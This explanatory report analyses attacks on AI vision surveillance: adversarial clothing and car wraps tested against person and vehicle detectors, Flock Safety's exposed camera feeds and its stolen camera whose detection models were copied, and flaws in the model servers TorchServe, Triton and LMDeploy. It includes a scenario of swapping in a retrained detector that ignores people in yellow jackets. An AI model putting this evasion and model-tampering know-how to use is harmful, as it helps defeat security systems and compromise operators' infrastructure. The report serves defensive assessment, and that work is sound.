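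Xiang and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, or about 32 by 32 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. The condition for the guarantee held for 62.1% of the test images. The defended classifier labelled 83.9% of clean images correctly, compared with about 55% for earlier defences with this kind of guarantee.

The main cost is computing time. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions along each side, the step s between masks and the mask's width m are

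$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n-p+1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p + s - 1$$

With six mask positions along each side, the stride s is 33 pixels and the mask width m is 64. The defence then classifies 36 masked copies of a typical clean image instead of the single original, and up to 1,296 when the predictions for the masked copies differ widely. Using fewer positions would save time but require larger masks, which hide more of the object and lower accuracy.

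The 62.1% is a share of labelled test images. An operator can't tell whether a new photograph would fall within that share, because the check requires the true label. The defender also has to assume a maximum patch size. Xiang and colleagues protect a classifier that gives one label per image, while surveillance requires a detector that draws a box around each person. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to classifiers that give several labels to one image, which suits street scenes better but still doesn't locate anyone. Clothing is harder for any such method to handle, because a mask large enough to cover a shirt and trousers would also cover most of the person.

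### One outfit against nine defences

Patch size also matters for defences without a proof. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested FNC, a defence that limits the unusually strong signals patches tend to produce inside a network, and found that it helped against patches of the usual size. They then made the patch's edges 1.5 times as long and used full knowledge of the defence to optimise the patch against the defended detector, which is called an adaptive attack. Against this larger patch, Faster R-CNN did no better with FNC than without it.

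A person carrying a huge board would attract attention, so the researchers turned to clothes. They rendered a 3D model of a person from many angles against different backgrounds and optimised the colour of every point on a shirt and trousers. They shifted the pattern slightly during optimisation so that small tailoring errors and differences in body shape wouldn't spoil it. They optimised one outfit against three versions of Faster R-CNN at once: one undefended, one defended by FNC, and one adversarially trained, meaning trained partly on adversarial examples made against it.

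Two people wore the printed clothes and turned in a circle about 4 metres from a camera. Each frame counted as one attempt. An attempt succeeded if no "person" box had both a score above 0.5 and an overlap above 0.5 with a box drawn by hand. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. This rule favours the attacker, because a confident box around the wearer's legs alone would count as a success even though it would still set off an alarm. All the reported rates are multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 frames from the two wearers together.

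| Defence | What it does | Success of clothes made against the undefended detector | Success of clothes made against all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | Trains the detector on adversarial examples | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| IDBD | Filters regions with unusually dense detail | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| UDF | Adds a trained frame to the image | 72.7% | 81.3% |
| LGS | Suppresses abrupt changes between pixels | 28.1% | 82.8% |
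| Jedi | Finds densely detailed regions and paints over them | 78.9% | 87.5% |
| APE | Finds and limits unusual signals in the network | 92.2% | 94.5% |
| SAC | Uses a second network to find and remove patches | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| NAPGuard | Uses a second network to locate patches | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| FNC | Limits strong signals throughout the network | 95.3% | 98.4% |

SAC and NAPGuard gave exactly the same results as no defence for every outfit tested. Their networks were trained to find patches, and most likely didn't recognise a full outfit as a patch.

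Adversarial training worked very well against clothes that weren't designed to defeat it, reducing the attack's success rate to 5.5%. A differently trained detector could still find the wearer, so the clothes don't simply obscure the human shape. Clothes made specifically against the adversarially trained detector fooled it in 76.6% of frames, but making them requires that detector's weights, which a well-run operator would keep private.

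Simulation did not reliably predict which defence would work best. In Zhang and colleagues' digital tests, Jedi was the strongest defence against the three-detector outfit, but it came fifth against the real clothes. They tested a second detector, FCOS, only in simulation, so the physical results apply only to Faster R-CNN, not to any camera on the market.

The wearer's position made a large difference. When the wearer faced the camera, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defence. Most defences did better when the wearer stood side-on and less of the pattern was visible. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing* (2025) argues that clothes optimised on single frames quickly lose their effect as the wearer walks, the fabric folds and the camera angle changes.

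As with the traffic signs, these rates are per frame. If frames were independent, a rate of 96.1% would give a 67% chance of staying hidden for ten frames in a row, while 64.8% would give about 1%. An intruder may do better by walking straight at the camera, which avoids the side views where the clothes work worst.

### A Hawaiian shirt from Berlin

Simon Weckert, a Berlin artist, made a brightly patterned shirt called Digital Camouflage in response to new AI-assisted cameras around Kottbusser Tor, a busy part of the city. According to PetaPixel's *This Hawaiian Shirt Tricks AI Surveillance Cameras Into Thinking You're Not Human*, he had another AI system try designs until one defeated the detector, then tested the shirt on YOLO. He says the saturated colours strongly activate the network's early layers, and the overlapping shapes break up the outline of the body.

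The shirt may well work that way, but a photograph of an undetected man doesn't establish it. A comparison with an ordinary, equally loud Hawaiian shirt would at least show whether the optimised pattern matters. The Czech technology site Letem světem Applem describes demonstration images in which YOLO draws boxes around passers-by and in some cases misses Weckert. Without a count of the images, we can't tell whether YOLO missed him in nearly all of them or very few.

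Weckert sells the shirts and treats them partly as a way to get people to ask how reliable automated surveillance is. He doesn't claim that they fool the systems police use, or that they work on every algorithm and in all conditions.

### The wrapped Toyota

Bill Swearingen, a security professional from Kansas City, makes larger claims for his project noRecognition, which he unveiled in August 2026 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. With Donut Media, a YouTube channel about cars, he covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of his patterns and drove it past a camera made by Flock Safety, an American company whose cameras read number plates and record a car's make, colour and other features. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We proved it was effective." Bitdefender reported that the camera recorded the car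 but its detection software logged nothing.

TechSpot also reported that Swearingen's patterns could defeat all 11 open-source algorithms he had tested. In Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), Swearingen says he has beaten each model but is still looking for one pattern that works across many. His 31.7 million tests were digital.

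Those tests may not have involved cars. hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), an amateur-radio blog's summary of the project's research, lists the 11 models as five person detectors, four face detectors and two face-recognition networks. This is a weak, second-hand source, but if its list is right, success against the 11 models is little evidence that a pattern can hide a Toyota. The blog gives one detailed result, from a simulation in which a person detector taken from a commercial camera missed the wearer in 148 of 240 tests (61.7%). It also says that the project compares each pattern with a plain black garment of the same size, which is the right control.

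Judging by Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the wrap looks less effective in Donut Media's video than in the August reports. The camera detected the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with over 90% confidence. According to Swearingen, it saves a photo only if confidence is at least 75%. With the bodywork wrapped, the camera still detected the car, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view. Carscoops doesn't quote a response from Flock. Before the video came out, Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* pointed out that the public evidence was one test on one camera, with no raw logs or independent audit.

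Covering a car's windows makes it look less like a car, whatever is printed on the wrap. Carscoops mentions no test with plain vinyl over the same surfaces, so it's unclear whether the pattern caused the result. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) compares stickers designed to hide vehicles from overhead cameras with controls of the same size. Much of the raw success against detectors came from having *any* object on the roof. With this effect subtracted, the attack's success rate was at most 2.6 percentage points on any detector. A test with printed stickers found no effect, though it was too small to rule out a success rate of up to 13.3%. A sticker seen from the air is very different from a full wrap seen from the roadside, but a plain wrap would have been an easy control to test on the Yaris.

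A wrap that fools the detector still leaves the car visible on camera. A guard watching live video would see it, and Carscoops notes that this one would be easy to pick out of a million. Later review depends on what the system saves. If Swearingen is right about the 75% threshold, a Flock camera that fails to recognise a car saves no photo of it. A camera that records continuously would have the footage, but the car would be missing from the searchable log, so an investigator would need some other way to know when to look.

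## Flock's cameras: exposed video feeds and detection software copied from a device

Flock Safety, which makes the plate-reading camera that the wrapped Toyota was meant to fool, had several security failures between November 2025 and September 2026. Strangers could watch live video from some of its cameras without a password, a researcher downloaded the locations of its devices, and hackers took down a camera from above a road and copied its contents. None of these failures involved an adversarial example, but the copied files included the models that detect vehicles and people. Anyone who has those files has a much better starting point for the attacks described in the earlier sections.

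Flock is so large that its mistakes can affect many people. According to Blaze Media's *Vandals got hold of a Flock camera* (2026), the mapping project DeFlock counts more than 140,000 plate readers in the United States, 81% of them run by Flock. Police can search records from their own cameras and often from other cities' cameras.

### Live video without a login

404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* reported that at least 60 of Flock's Condor cameras were streaming to the open internet in December 2025. Condors can turn, tilt and zoom, and Flock designed them to follow people instead of reading license plates. Anyone who found an exposed camera could watch live video, download 30 days of recordings, read the logs and change the settings. Outsiders could also delete video, according to WPTV's *Flock Safety exposed live police camera feeds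 in internet data breach*. A 404 Media reporter confirmed the exposure by standing under a camera in Bakersfield, California, and watching himself on his phone.

The technologist Benn Jordan discovered the problem and shared it with Jon Gaines, a security researcher. Jordan told WPTV that he could work out that a particular woman walked alone on a forest trail at 7 p.m. A month of recordings can reveal a habit that a single sighting on a live feed would not. Jordan also used publicly available tools to identify some of the people in the footage.

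Flock told police departments that the exposed cameras were a small number of units used to test compatibility with mobile carriers. It called the exposure an "isolated configuration issue", said it had fixed the problem promptly once it was identified, and disputed Jordan's claims. The sixty cameras are a tiny share of Flock's network, but they were filming real people in public places, including children on a playground. The OECD's incident monitor lists a local news report about an exposed camera in Douglas County under *Flock Safety AI Cameras Exposed, Leading to Widespread Privacy Breaches*.

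### How a stranger finds a camera

A stranger can connect to a camera if it has a public internet address and the network allows incoming connections. Home routers normally block these connections, and mobile carriers often do too because many of their devices share one public address. But a business can usually order a mobile connection with its own public address, which is convenient for engineers who test devices remotely. A setting like this would fit Flock's explanation, but its statements to WPTV don't identify the faulty setting.

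Keeping the address secret gives little protection. The older and still widely used kind of internet address has about 4.3 billion possible values, and a computer that tries a million a second can check them all for one type of service in 72 minutes. Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, scans this way continuously. It sends a connection request to each address, stores the replies, and lets people search them. The reply from a camera's web page often contains the product's name. Jordan and Gaines found many of the Condors through Shodan.

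Either private networking or authentication would have kept strangers out, but the exposed Condors evidently had neither. With private networking, the carrier passes traffic from a company's devices only to that company's own network, so nobody elsewhere can connect to them. Authentication requires a login before the camera shows anything. Flock could also have searched Shodan for its own products every day, which would have cost very little and might have revealed the mistake before Jordan did.

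Someone with access to the control panel has little need for an adversarial shirt because they can delete the recording. The feed would also help anyone designing such a shirt. Condor cameras can zoom in on people automatically, so a wearer could watch the stream to see whether the camera follows them. This amounts to black-box access to the detector, including the effects of the real lens and image processing. The designer could also use archived footage to tailor the pattern to that camera's view.

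### The location database

The cybersecurity researcher Joshua Michael had found a different weakness a month earlier. When someone logs in to a website, the server usually gives their browser a token, a string of characters that the browser sends with each request to prove it has permission. Flock's website gave Michael a token without asking him to log in, according to Tom's Hardware's *Flock seeks to have security researchers' map of Flock cameras taken down*. He used it to query ArcGIS, an outside mapping service that Flock relied on, and retrieved a database of Flock's devices.

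Michael reported the flaw on 13 November 2025 and wrote twice more before anyone answered. Flock thanked him and promised to follow up, but he says it never did. The company apparently fixed the flaw in January 2026, after he published his findings.

Headlines about 335,701 cameras overstate the size of Flock's network. The database behind that figure covers current, future and decommissioned devices, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Forces Website Showing Camera Locations To Shut Down, Because 'Transparency Matters'*. It lists 175,269 plate readers, 44,116 cameras that turn and zoom, and 27,341 audio sensors that detect sounds such as gunshots. Flock says it has 120,000 cameras, and the future and decommissioned devices could account for much of the difference.

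Accounts also differ on how much Michael could reach. Jalopnik describes an exposed key that opened Flock's whole operating platform, including live locations of drones, police cars and individual officers. Tom's Hardware describes only the mapping data and quotes Michael saying he never bypassed a login. Even the narrower account is serious, because a driver with the device locations can plan a route around the cameras, which is far more reliable than wrapping the car.

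To prevent this, the server should have checked who was requesting a token before issuing it and limited public tokens to public data. Monitoring for unusually large downloads would have been a second safeguard. Michael argues that Flock either failed to notice his download or knew about it and kept quiet.

In January 2026 Flock published a statement that its cloud platform had never been hacked. That could be true if "hacked" means that a criminal broke into the cloud servers. Jalopnik's *How Easy Is It To Hack Flock Cameras?* quotes a broader claim from the same statement, "There has not been a leak of Flock information," which is very hard to reconcile with Michael's database or with the Condor recordings that anyone could download.

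Michael put the locations on a public map in September 2026. The next day, a firm working for Flock complained that the site infringed Flock's trademark, and a day later Flock's lawyer sent a letter alleging unauthorised access to the company's systems, according to FIRE's *Flock is using trademark law to silence critics*. FIRE, a free-speech group, regards the complaint as retaliation. Flock can't retrieve the data with legal letters, and Proton, a Swiss privacy company, has since put up its own map, as Tom's Hardware's *Proton hosts Flock map revealing over 300,000 cameras* reports.

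### Passwords without a second check

Until August 2026, a police department could let its officers search Flock's records with just a password. Flock offered multi-factor authentication, which protects against stolen passwords by asking for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. But 3% of its law-enforcement customers declined to turn it on before Flock made it compulsory for everyone.

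Because departments share their records, even 3% of them declining the second check can put the others' records at risk. *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (Cox, 2026) reports that more than 2,000 organisations could search the cameras of Alpharetta, a suburb of Atlanta. If 3% of those organisations had declined the check, about 60 would have been protecting Alpharetta's records with passwords alone. An intruder who logged in through one of them could have searched those records however careful Alpharetta itself was.

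Jordan also found a post on a Russian-language forum that appeared to be selling police accounts with access to Flock. Jalopnik treats this as an allegation, and the post doesn't prove that the accounts worked. Requiring multi-factor login from the beginning would have made such accounts much harder to use.

Two further disclosures revealed how the system works but did not give anyone access to it. 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI* reports that Flock accidentally exposed training materials for the people who label its footage, along with a panel that tracked their work. WIRED's reporters reconstructed part of the police search interface from code that Flock sends to officers' browsers, according to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*. Flock should have put the training materials behind a login, but a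 browser has to receive the code it runs, so a company should assume that outsiders will eventually read its interface code.

### The key beside the data

Gaines had already published a white paper in November 2025 about what someone with physical access to a Flock plate reader could do. He bought one second-hand and got into its internal data in less than 30 seconds. He could also install his own software on it. Flock replied that an attacker would need physical access and detailed knowledge of the hardware. In March 2026, Chris Castaldo, Flock's chief information security officer, added that the findings were legitimate but of low severity. He said the device had never been used by a customer or received the updates that a working camera installs automatically.

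Castaldo's point about updates is a fair objection to the experiment, but the need for physical access does little to protect equipment that hangs beside public roads. In September 2026 a group calling itself stegan0gram removed a camera in use above a roadway and copied nearly all of its storage. The group gave the files to 404 Media and to Distributed Denial of Secrets, a non-profit that publishes leaked data. The non-profit passed them to WIRED.

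The camera runs on Android, and some sections of its storage were unencrypted. One of these held a key that unlocked another section, where the camera kept recorded media. Thubron (2026), in *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips*, reports that the clips lasted one or two seconds each, for a total of about 8 to 15 hours of video. Much of the most sensitive storage stayed encrypted. The hackers did not break into Flock's cloud network.

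According to some reports, the hackers also extracted 1.6 million images. That number comes from about 21 days of the camera's logs, which recorded how many images it had generated, not how many were still on the device.

Flock had earlier said that images remain on a camera only briefly before it uploads them. This camera may have held so much video because it was failing to clear old files, though the published accounts don't establish whether it was. Its logs contain more than 27,000 errors from attempts to save full-size images when the storage was full, along with many crashes and restarts. If the camera was failing in this way, Flock's description was accurate for a properly working device but not for this one.

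An encryption key can end up next to the data it protects because a camera on a pole has to restart by itself after a power cut. A laptop can ask its owner for a password when it starts, but the camera needs the key on board. The usual solution is for a protected part of the processor, or a separate security chip, to create the key and never release it. The camera's software sends encrypted data to this hardware and gets readable data back. Someone who copies the camera's storage then gets only encrypted files, without the key to read them.

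A thief who keeps the whole camera might still start it with altered software and use the chip to decrypt everything. Verified boot is meant to stop this. Starting with the first code to run, each piece of software checks the digital signature on the next until the system is running. If someone has changed any of the software, its signature no longer matches, and the camera can block startup or use of the key.

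Neither control is enough by itself. Verified boot wouldn't prevent someone from reading an unencrypted section directly off a memory chip, because that doesn't involve starting the camera.

### Flock's penetration test

Flock published its own evidence six days after the report on the copied camera. *Flock Security Testing 2026* (Castaldo, 2026) describes a penetration test, in which a company pays outsiders to try to break into its systems. The security firm Bishop Fox tested Flock's cameras, apps, cloud servers and source code between January and March 2026. The firm had full access to the code, which made the test more demanding than one without that access.

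Bishop Fox found 36 issues. According to Castaldo, Flock has fixed 24 of them, and Bishop Fox has confirmed the fixes. The fixed issues include both critical findings and all seven high-severity ones.

The issues he lists by severity add up to 28, eight short of the total, and the fixes he lists add up to 25. The missing eight may be minor observations rated below "low," but he doesn't mention such a rating. Customers can download the full report, but the public has only his summary.

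One of the fixes added verified boot to the older plate readers. Castaldo says this solves the publicly reported problem of thieves getting at images stored on a stolen device. Verified boot should also stop an intruder from running altered software, which was a large part of what Gaines demonstrated. It is less clear whether it would have stopped stegan0gram, because that depends on how the group read the storage and whether this camera had received the update. In the post, Castaldo doesn't mention the group or say whether Flock has moved the key into hardware.

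Flock left one medium-severity finding open. Its first generation of plate readers runs Android 8.1, which no longer receives regular security updates. Flock writes its own patches, adapting fixes from newer versions, instead of replacing the hardware, which would be the straightforward remedy. This can work, since Android's code is public and Flock controls every device. However, Flock's engineers have to notice each relevant flaw and adapt the fix themselves for as long as the cameras stay in use, and an outsider can't easily tell whether they are keeping up.

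The test deserves some credit, particularly because Flock gave the testers its source code. But it could easily have missed a mistake like the Condor exposure, where a few devices had the wrong settings. Finding such mistakes requires frequent checks of every device in the field. Castaldo says Flock continuously scans its production applications and infrastructure.

Flock told reporters that removing its equipment is illegal, that it had received no report about the copied software through its disclosure programme, and that it did not have enough detail to assess the claims.

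### What the copied models give an attacker

The camera does only part of the identification of a car. Its software detects vehicles, people, bicycles and number plates, recording where a person appears in the picture and how confident the model is. It then crops the picture to the useful parts and uploads them over the mobile network. Flock's servers apparently read the plate and work out the car's make, model and colour, and the hackers did not recover the models for those tasks. The investigators found no sign that the camera recognises faces.

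Digital Trends reports that WIRED ran the recovered detection models on test footage and that the models picked out a person in a selfie. The models therefore work outside the camera, and anyone who has them has white-box access to the detection stage.

Computing gradients may still take some work. Engineers often compress models for small devices by rounding the weights to a few hundred possible values, and rounding steps have no useful gradient. To get gradients from such a model, an attacker would have to rebuild it in ordinary training software, using the weights and structure in the file. The reports don't give the format of Flock's models.

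Even an attacker who skipped the rebuilding would be much better off than one who attacks a cloud service. The score-based attack of Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 11,550 queries, which would have taken 12 days under a limit of 1,000 a day. At 30 images a second on the attacker's own computer, the same number takes under seven minutes. (That attack was on a classifier, and a detector may need more.)

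A digital attack that works on the copied models might not hide a real car. The camera typically takes about 28 images of a passing vehicle at different exposures, and sometimes more than 100. If one detection is enough to save a record and each image is treated as independent, a pattern that hides the car in 96% of images would avoid detection in all 28 only 32% of the time.

If the camera uploads only the crops, the server never receives an image of a car that the camera fails to detect. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers find encryption keys stored on stolen Flock camera despite company's denials* reports that the camera sends the original images along with the crops. If so, a second model on the server, which the attacker has no copy of, might find a car that the camera's model missed.

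Causing false detections may be easier than avoiding detection. The plate detector already mistook bumper stickers, dealership frames and an American flag patch on a motorcyclist's saddlebag for number plates, without anyone trying to fool it. Someone with a copy of the model could design a sticker that it reliably detects as a plate. The useless crops would waste some storage and bandwidth, but a false plate number would enter the records only if the server's reader also accepted the sticker.

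No attack built from the copied models appears to have been reported by early November 2026. Swearingen's noRecognition patterns came earlier. *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (Tsui, 2026) described them on 18 August, about a month before news of the copied camera. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because the files have reached at least four groups and a driver with a working pattern would have good reason to keep it quiet.

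Changing a password or key doesn't help once someone has copied the models' weights. Flock could retrain the detectors and send the new ones to its cameras, which it updates centrally. An attack computed on the old models would then have to transfer to the new ones, which would probably make it less reliable. But if Flock used the same network design and much of the same footage, the old models would still be unusually good substitutes for the new ones.

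Keys held in hardware could also protect the model files on future cameras, at least against someone who only copies the storage. The camera has to decrypt a model to run it, so a skilled attacker with a working device might still read the model from memory. Keeping the model on a server avoids this problem, but the camera then has to send more pictures over the mobile network. Flock reads plates on its servers, which is probably why stegan0gram did not get a copy of the plate reader.

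## Model servers left open: TorchServe, Triton and LMDeploy

Keeping a model on a server, as Flock does with its plate reader, protects the model only while outsiders can't control the server. A model server is software that loads a trained model and answers prediction requests over a network. Between 2023 and 2026, security researchers found serious faults in three of them. TorchServe let outsiders load their own models, Triton revealed a name that gave access to its private memory, and LMDeploy fetched images from any address a user supplied. The published reports describe an actual attack only on LMDeploy, against decoy servers.

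### What a model server exposes

Amazon and Meta maintained TorchServe for models built with PyTorch, a machine-learning library. PyTorch's *TorchServe* lists ready-made vision components that take an image and return the name of an object, a list of boxes around objects, or a map of which pixels belong to which class.

The server listens on several ports, which are numbered connection points on one machine. Port 8080 takes prediction requests, and anyone who can reach it without a login would not face the price or daily limit that slowed the attacks on Clarifai's service.

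Port 8081 is the management interface. According to PyTorch's *Management API*, an operator can use it to list the loaded models, add or delete a model, change how many processes run it, and set its default version. The interface has no command for downloading weights, but its description of a model includes the address the server loaded it from. If that is an unprotected web address, an outsider can fetch the file.

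Replacing a model does more damage than copying it. Suppose the warehouse from the first section runs its person detector this way. An intruder adds a second version, retrained to ignore anyone in a yellow jacket, and makes it the default. The gate software still requests the person detector by name but now gets results from the intruder's version, which would pass any test the operator ran on ordinary pictures. Unlike any printed shirt so far, the replacement would also work for every camera connected to that server, in any light and from any angle.

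The metrics on port 8082, such as request counts and response times, are mostly harmless. But if the gate camera sends a picture only when something moves, anyone who can read the request count can tell when the warehouse is empty.

The server also has a model store, a folder of model files. A TorchServe model file contains weights and Python code, which may, for instance, prepare the image and interpret the output. Anyone who can read the folder has white-box access to the models. An attacker who can get their own file loaded is close to controlling the machine, because TorchServe runs whatever code the file contains, as PyTorch's *Security Policy* warns. Many operators run the server in a container, which keeps a program partly separate from the rest of the computer, but PyTorch says this does not guarantee isolation from a malicious model file.

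### TorchServe's management interface

A program that listens on 127.0.0.1 (localhost) accepts connections only from its own machine, while one that listens on 0.0.0.0 accepts them from every network the machine is connected to. In 2023 Oligo Security found that TorchServe's management interface listened on 0.0.0.0, both in the configuration shown in the installation guide and in the standard container, although the documentation gave localhost as the default. The interface also had no login. Oligo sells software for detecting such problems.

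The default is probably open because localhost inside a container means the container itself, so a server that listens only there can't receive requests from outside the container. People who build containers therefore tend to choose 0.0.0.0 and rely on the operator to open only the necessary ports. Operators often copy a command from a tutorial instead. AWS's *Inference*, an undated tutorial that serves an ImageNet model with TorchServe, gives a start command that opens the management port along with the prediction port. If a reader copied it, only a firewall would have protected the management interface from the internet.

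Oligo also found that TorchServe would download a model from any web address by default, although its allowed_urls setting could restrict downloads to trusted sites. This kind of fault is called server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an outsider gets the server to make a request on their behalf. Together, the two faults let a stranger run code on a default TorchServe installation they could reach.

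Oligo also found that TorchServe unsafely used SnakeYAML, a library that reads configuration files, so a malicious configuration file inside a model could run code. This bug made little practical difference because a model file could run code anyway.

Responsibility for the other two faults is harder to assign. NVD's *CVE-2023-43654 Detail*, the record in the US government's vulnerability database, makes users responsible for configuring allowed_urls. That is fair to someone who opened the management port on purpose, but it seems harsh on an operator who read that the interface was local, had no reason to doubt it, and so saw no need to restrict model sources. Users inherited this misconfiguration from the developers.

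The repairs came in stages:

- In September 2023 Amazon updated its own TorchServe containers, and on 2 October Meta changed the management interface's default.
- Version 0.8.2 added a warning for operators who left allowed_urls at its default, but it still let them do so.
- Version 0.11.0 closed a way around the setting. Corgea's *TorchServe vulnerable to bypass of allowed_urls configuration* explains that someone could refer to an already downloaded file without giving its address again, which skipped the check.
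- Version 0.11.1 required a token with each request and switched off the loading and deleting of models after start-up, according to the release notes on SourceForge.

Version 0.8.2 included a warning, but SecurityWeek reported that an AWS advisory described this version as patching the flaws. An operator who relied on the advisory could have upgraded and still had a server that accepted models from anywhere.

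The later defaults are much better. PyTorch's *Model API Control* shows a server that starts with the image classifier ResNet-18 and refuses a request to add a second one, SqueezeNet. But allowed_urls still permits every address by default, and the quick-start commands for language models in PyTorch's code repository turn off the token check.

TorchServe's maintainers say they plan no more security patches, so operators who keep using it will have to find and fix new flaws themselves. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects, listed its code repository as archived by August 2025. AWS offers remaining users containers built on another server, Ray Serve, in a post preserved by HKU SPACE, *Simplify and support your TorchServe workloads using Ray Serve Deep Learning Containers*.

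The Register reported that none of the three companies had seen signs of exploitation of the 2023 flaws. This is weak reassurance, because evidence of an attack would be in the server operator's logs. Oligo Security later wrote that an example exploit appeared in Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing break-ins, shortly after the disclosure. After that, an attacker would have needed very little skill.

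### What a scan of the internet can count

Oligo says that a simple scan found tens of thousands of exposed addresses, many of them belonging to Fortune 500 companies. The same post gives the number of vulnerable servers as "thousands". The address count may overstate the number of real servers, because a company can run one service on many addresses and some of the machines that answer a scan are decoys researchers set up to record attacks.

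The scan also doesn't show how many of the servers handled images. TorchServe serves text classifiers and language models too, and the servers look alike from outside. A scanner could request the list of models from each open management interface, and a name like "resnet-18" would be a good clue to an image model, but Oligo published no breakdown by model type.

Most other scans of AI servers look for software that runs language models. They are decent evidence that people who deploy AI often leave servers open, and vision engineers are probably not much more careful, since they use many of the same containers and tutorials. But nobody can turn these counts into a number of exposed vision systems. The scans also miss servers on private networks, such as those inside factories. The categories have begun to overlap too, since a scan may count a vision-language model server as a language-model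 server even though it accepts images.

### Triton's error message

NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server runs models from any of the major machine-learning libraries. It passes each request to a backend, a component that runs a particular kind of model. Several other backends internally use the one for models written in Python. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* (August 2025), by the cloud-security company Wiz, describes how an attacker could combine a modest fault in that Python backend with another in the main server to take it over.

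The Python backend consists of two processes that exchange data through shared memory, a region of memory that more than one program can use. A program needs a region's name to open it. The name of the backend's private region ended in a long random identifier that nobody could realistically guess, so the name worked much like a password.

Triton also lets users pass data through shared memory for speed. An uncompressed 1920 by 1080 colour frame takes up 6.2 megabytes, so a camera recording 30 frames a second produces about 187 megabytes every second. If the camera software runs on the same machine as Triton, it can put each frame in a shared region and give Triton the region's name, which is much faster than sending the frame through a network connection.

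The first fault was that an oversized request made the backend fail and return an error message containing the full name of the private region. The second was that when a user registered a region by name, Triton did not check whether it belonged to that user or to Triton itself. An outsider who had seen the error message could therefore register the private region as their own, then read from it and write to it through ordinary prediction requests. The region also held the data structures that the two processes used to coordinate their work. Wiz concluded that an attacker could run code by corrupting these structures, but it did not publish how.

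Each fault looks minor by itself. Programmers put internal names in error messages to help them find bugs, and a function that accepts a region's name is harmless if users know only the names of their own regions.

Unlike TorchServe's open port, these problems were bugs, and no setting in the configuration file would have looked wrong. Operators did choose whether to let strangers send requests. Wiz describes an attacker with no login, so any vulnerable server open to the public was at risk, but Wiz does not say how many such servers there were.

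Wiz reported the faults on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA released the fixes in version 25.07 on 4 August. Two days later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation, in an assessment reproduced by GCVE (2025). CISA also judged that an attack would be hard to automate but would give the attacker total control. The assessment doesn't cover the following months, when attackers could compare the old code with the new.

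### LMDeploy's image loader

LMDeploy, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, serves both text-only and vision-language models. A user asking about a picture can send the picture itself or a web address where the server can find it. An address is convenient because it takes only one line, while a picture embedded in a text request usually grows by a third because the software has to encode it as ordinary characters.

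The image loader fetched any address it received without checking where it led. This is server-side request forgery, as in TorchServe, but the address is for an image instead of a model. The server is inside the operator's network and can often reach databases and administration pages that the public can't. A user could supply one of those addresses, and the server would try to fetch an image from it. Even if the user never sees the content, differences between the server's replies can reveal which machines exist.

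The most important internal address on a cloud server is that of the cloud company's metadata service, which each virtual machine can query for information about itself, often including temporary credentials for the customer's account. With those credentials, an intruder might open the storage where the customer keeps its training images and model files. The Hacker News (2026), which credits the discovery to Igor Stepansky of Orca Security, lists stolen cloud credentials and access to internal services among the possible consequences.

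GitHub published the advisory for CVE-2026-33626 on 21 April 2026. The security company Sysdig (2026), which runs honeypots (decoy servers that record attacks), saw the first attempt to exploit the flaw 12 hours and 31 minutes later. In one eight-minute session, the attacker used the image loader to search the network behind the server, and the targets included Amazon's metadata service.

So somebody was ready to use the flaw within hours and knew what to look for. The target was a decoy, so the session harmed nobody, but we can't tell from it how many real servers attackers tried or whether they got credentials from any of them. They may also have reached other servers sooner.

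The missing check was a bug, but the damage it could do in a given deployment depended on who could send requests, which internal machines the server could reach, and what its cloud credentials allowed. Blocking a list of forbidden addresses is not enough to fix it, because an outsider can register an innocent-looking domain name that leads to an internal machine, or set up a public web page that redirects to one. The server has to check the final IP address each time it connects.

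### Matching the controls to the faults

PyTorch's security policy recommends four controls relevant to these incidents: isolating the server on the network, requiring authentication, checking where models come from, and limiting the addresses from which the server downloads them. For Triton, BeyondMachines refers operators to NVIDIA's secure deployment guide. The table shows how each control would have affected the three faults.

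| Control | TorchServe | Triton | LMDeploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Keeps outsiders away from the management interface | Keeps outsiders away if only the company's own programs need predictions | Same as Triton |
| Authentication | Stops anyone without the management token | Stops strangers but not a malicious customer | Same as Triton |
| Signed models | Stops a stranger's model from loading | No effect on the break-in | No effect on the break-in |
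| Restricted outgoing requests | Stops the server from downloading a stranger's model | Makes it harder to send stolen weights out | Stops the search of the internal network |

**Network isolation** would have been the easiest fix for TorchServe, where one line in the configuration file restricts the management interface to localhost. It is harder to apply to a service that sells predictions to the public, but such a service can put its model server behind a gateway that forwards only prediction requests. This would probably have stopped the attack on Triton, which depended on a separate request to register the shared memory. It would not have helped with LMDeploy, where the malicious address arrived inside an ordinary question about a picture.

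Authentication works best when different jobs require different tokens. TorchServe uses one token for predictions and another for management, so a thief who extracted the prediction token from a stolen camera could send queries but not replace the model. PyTorch also advises operators to encrypt connections, because anyone who can read unencrypted traffic could copy the token.

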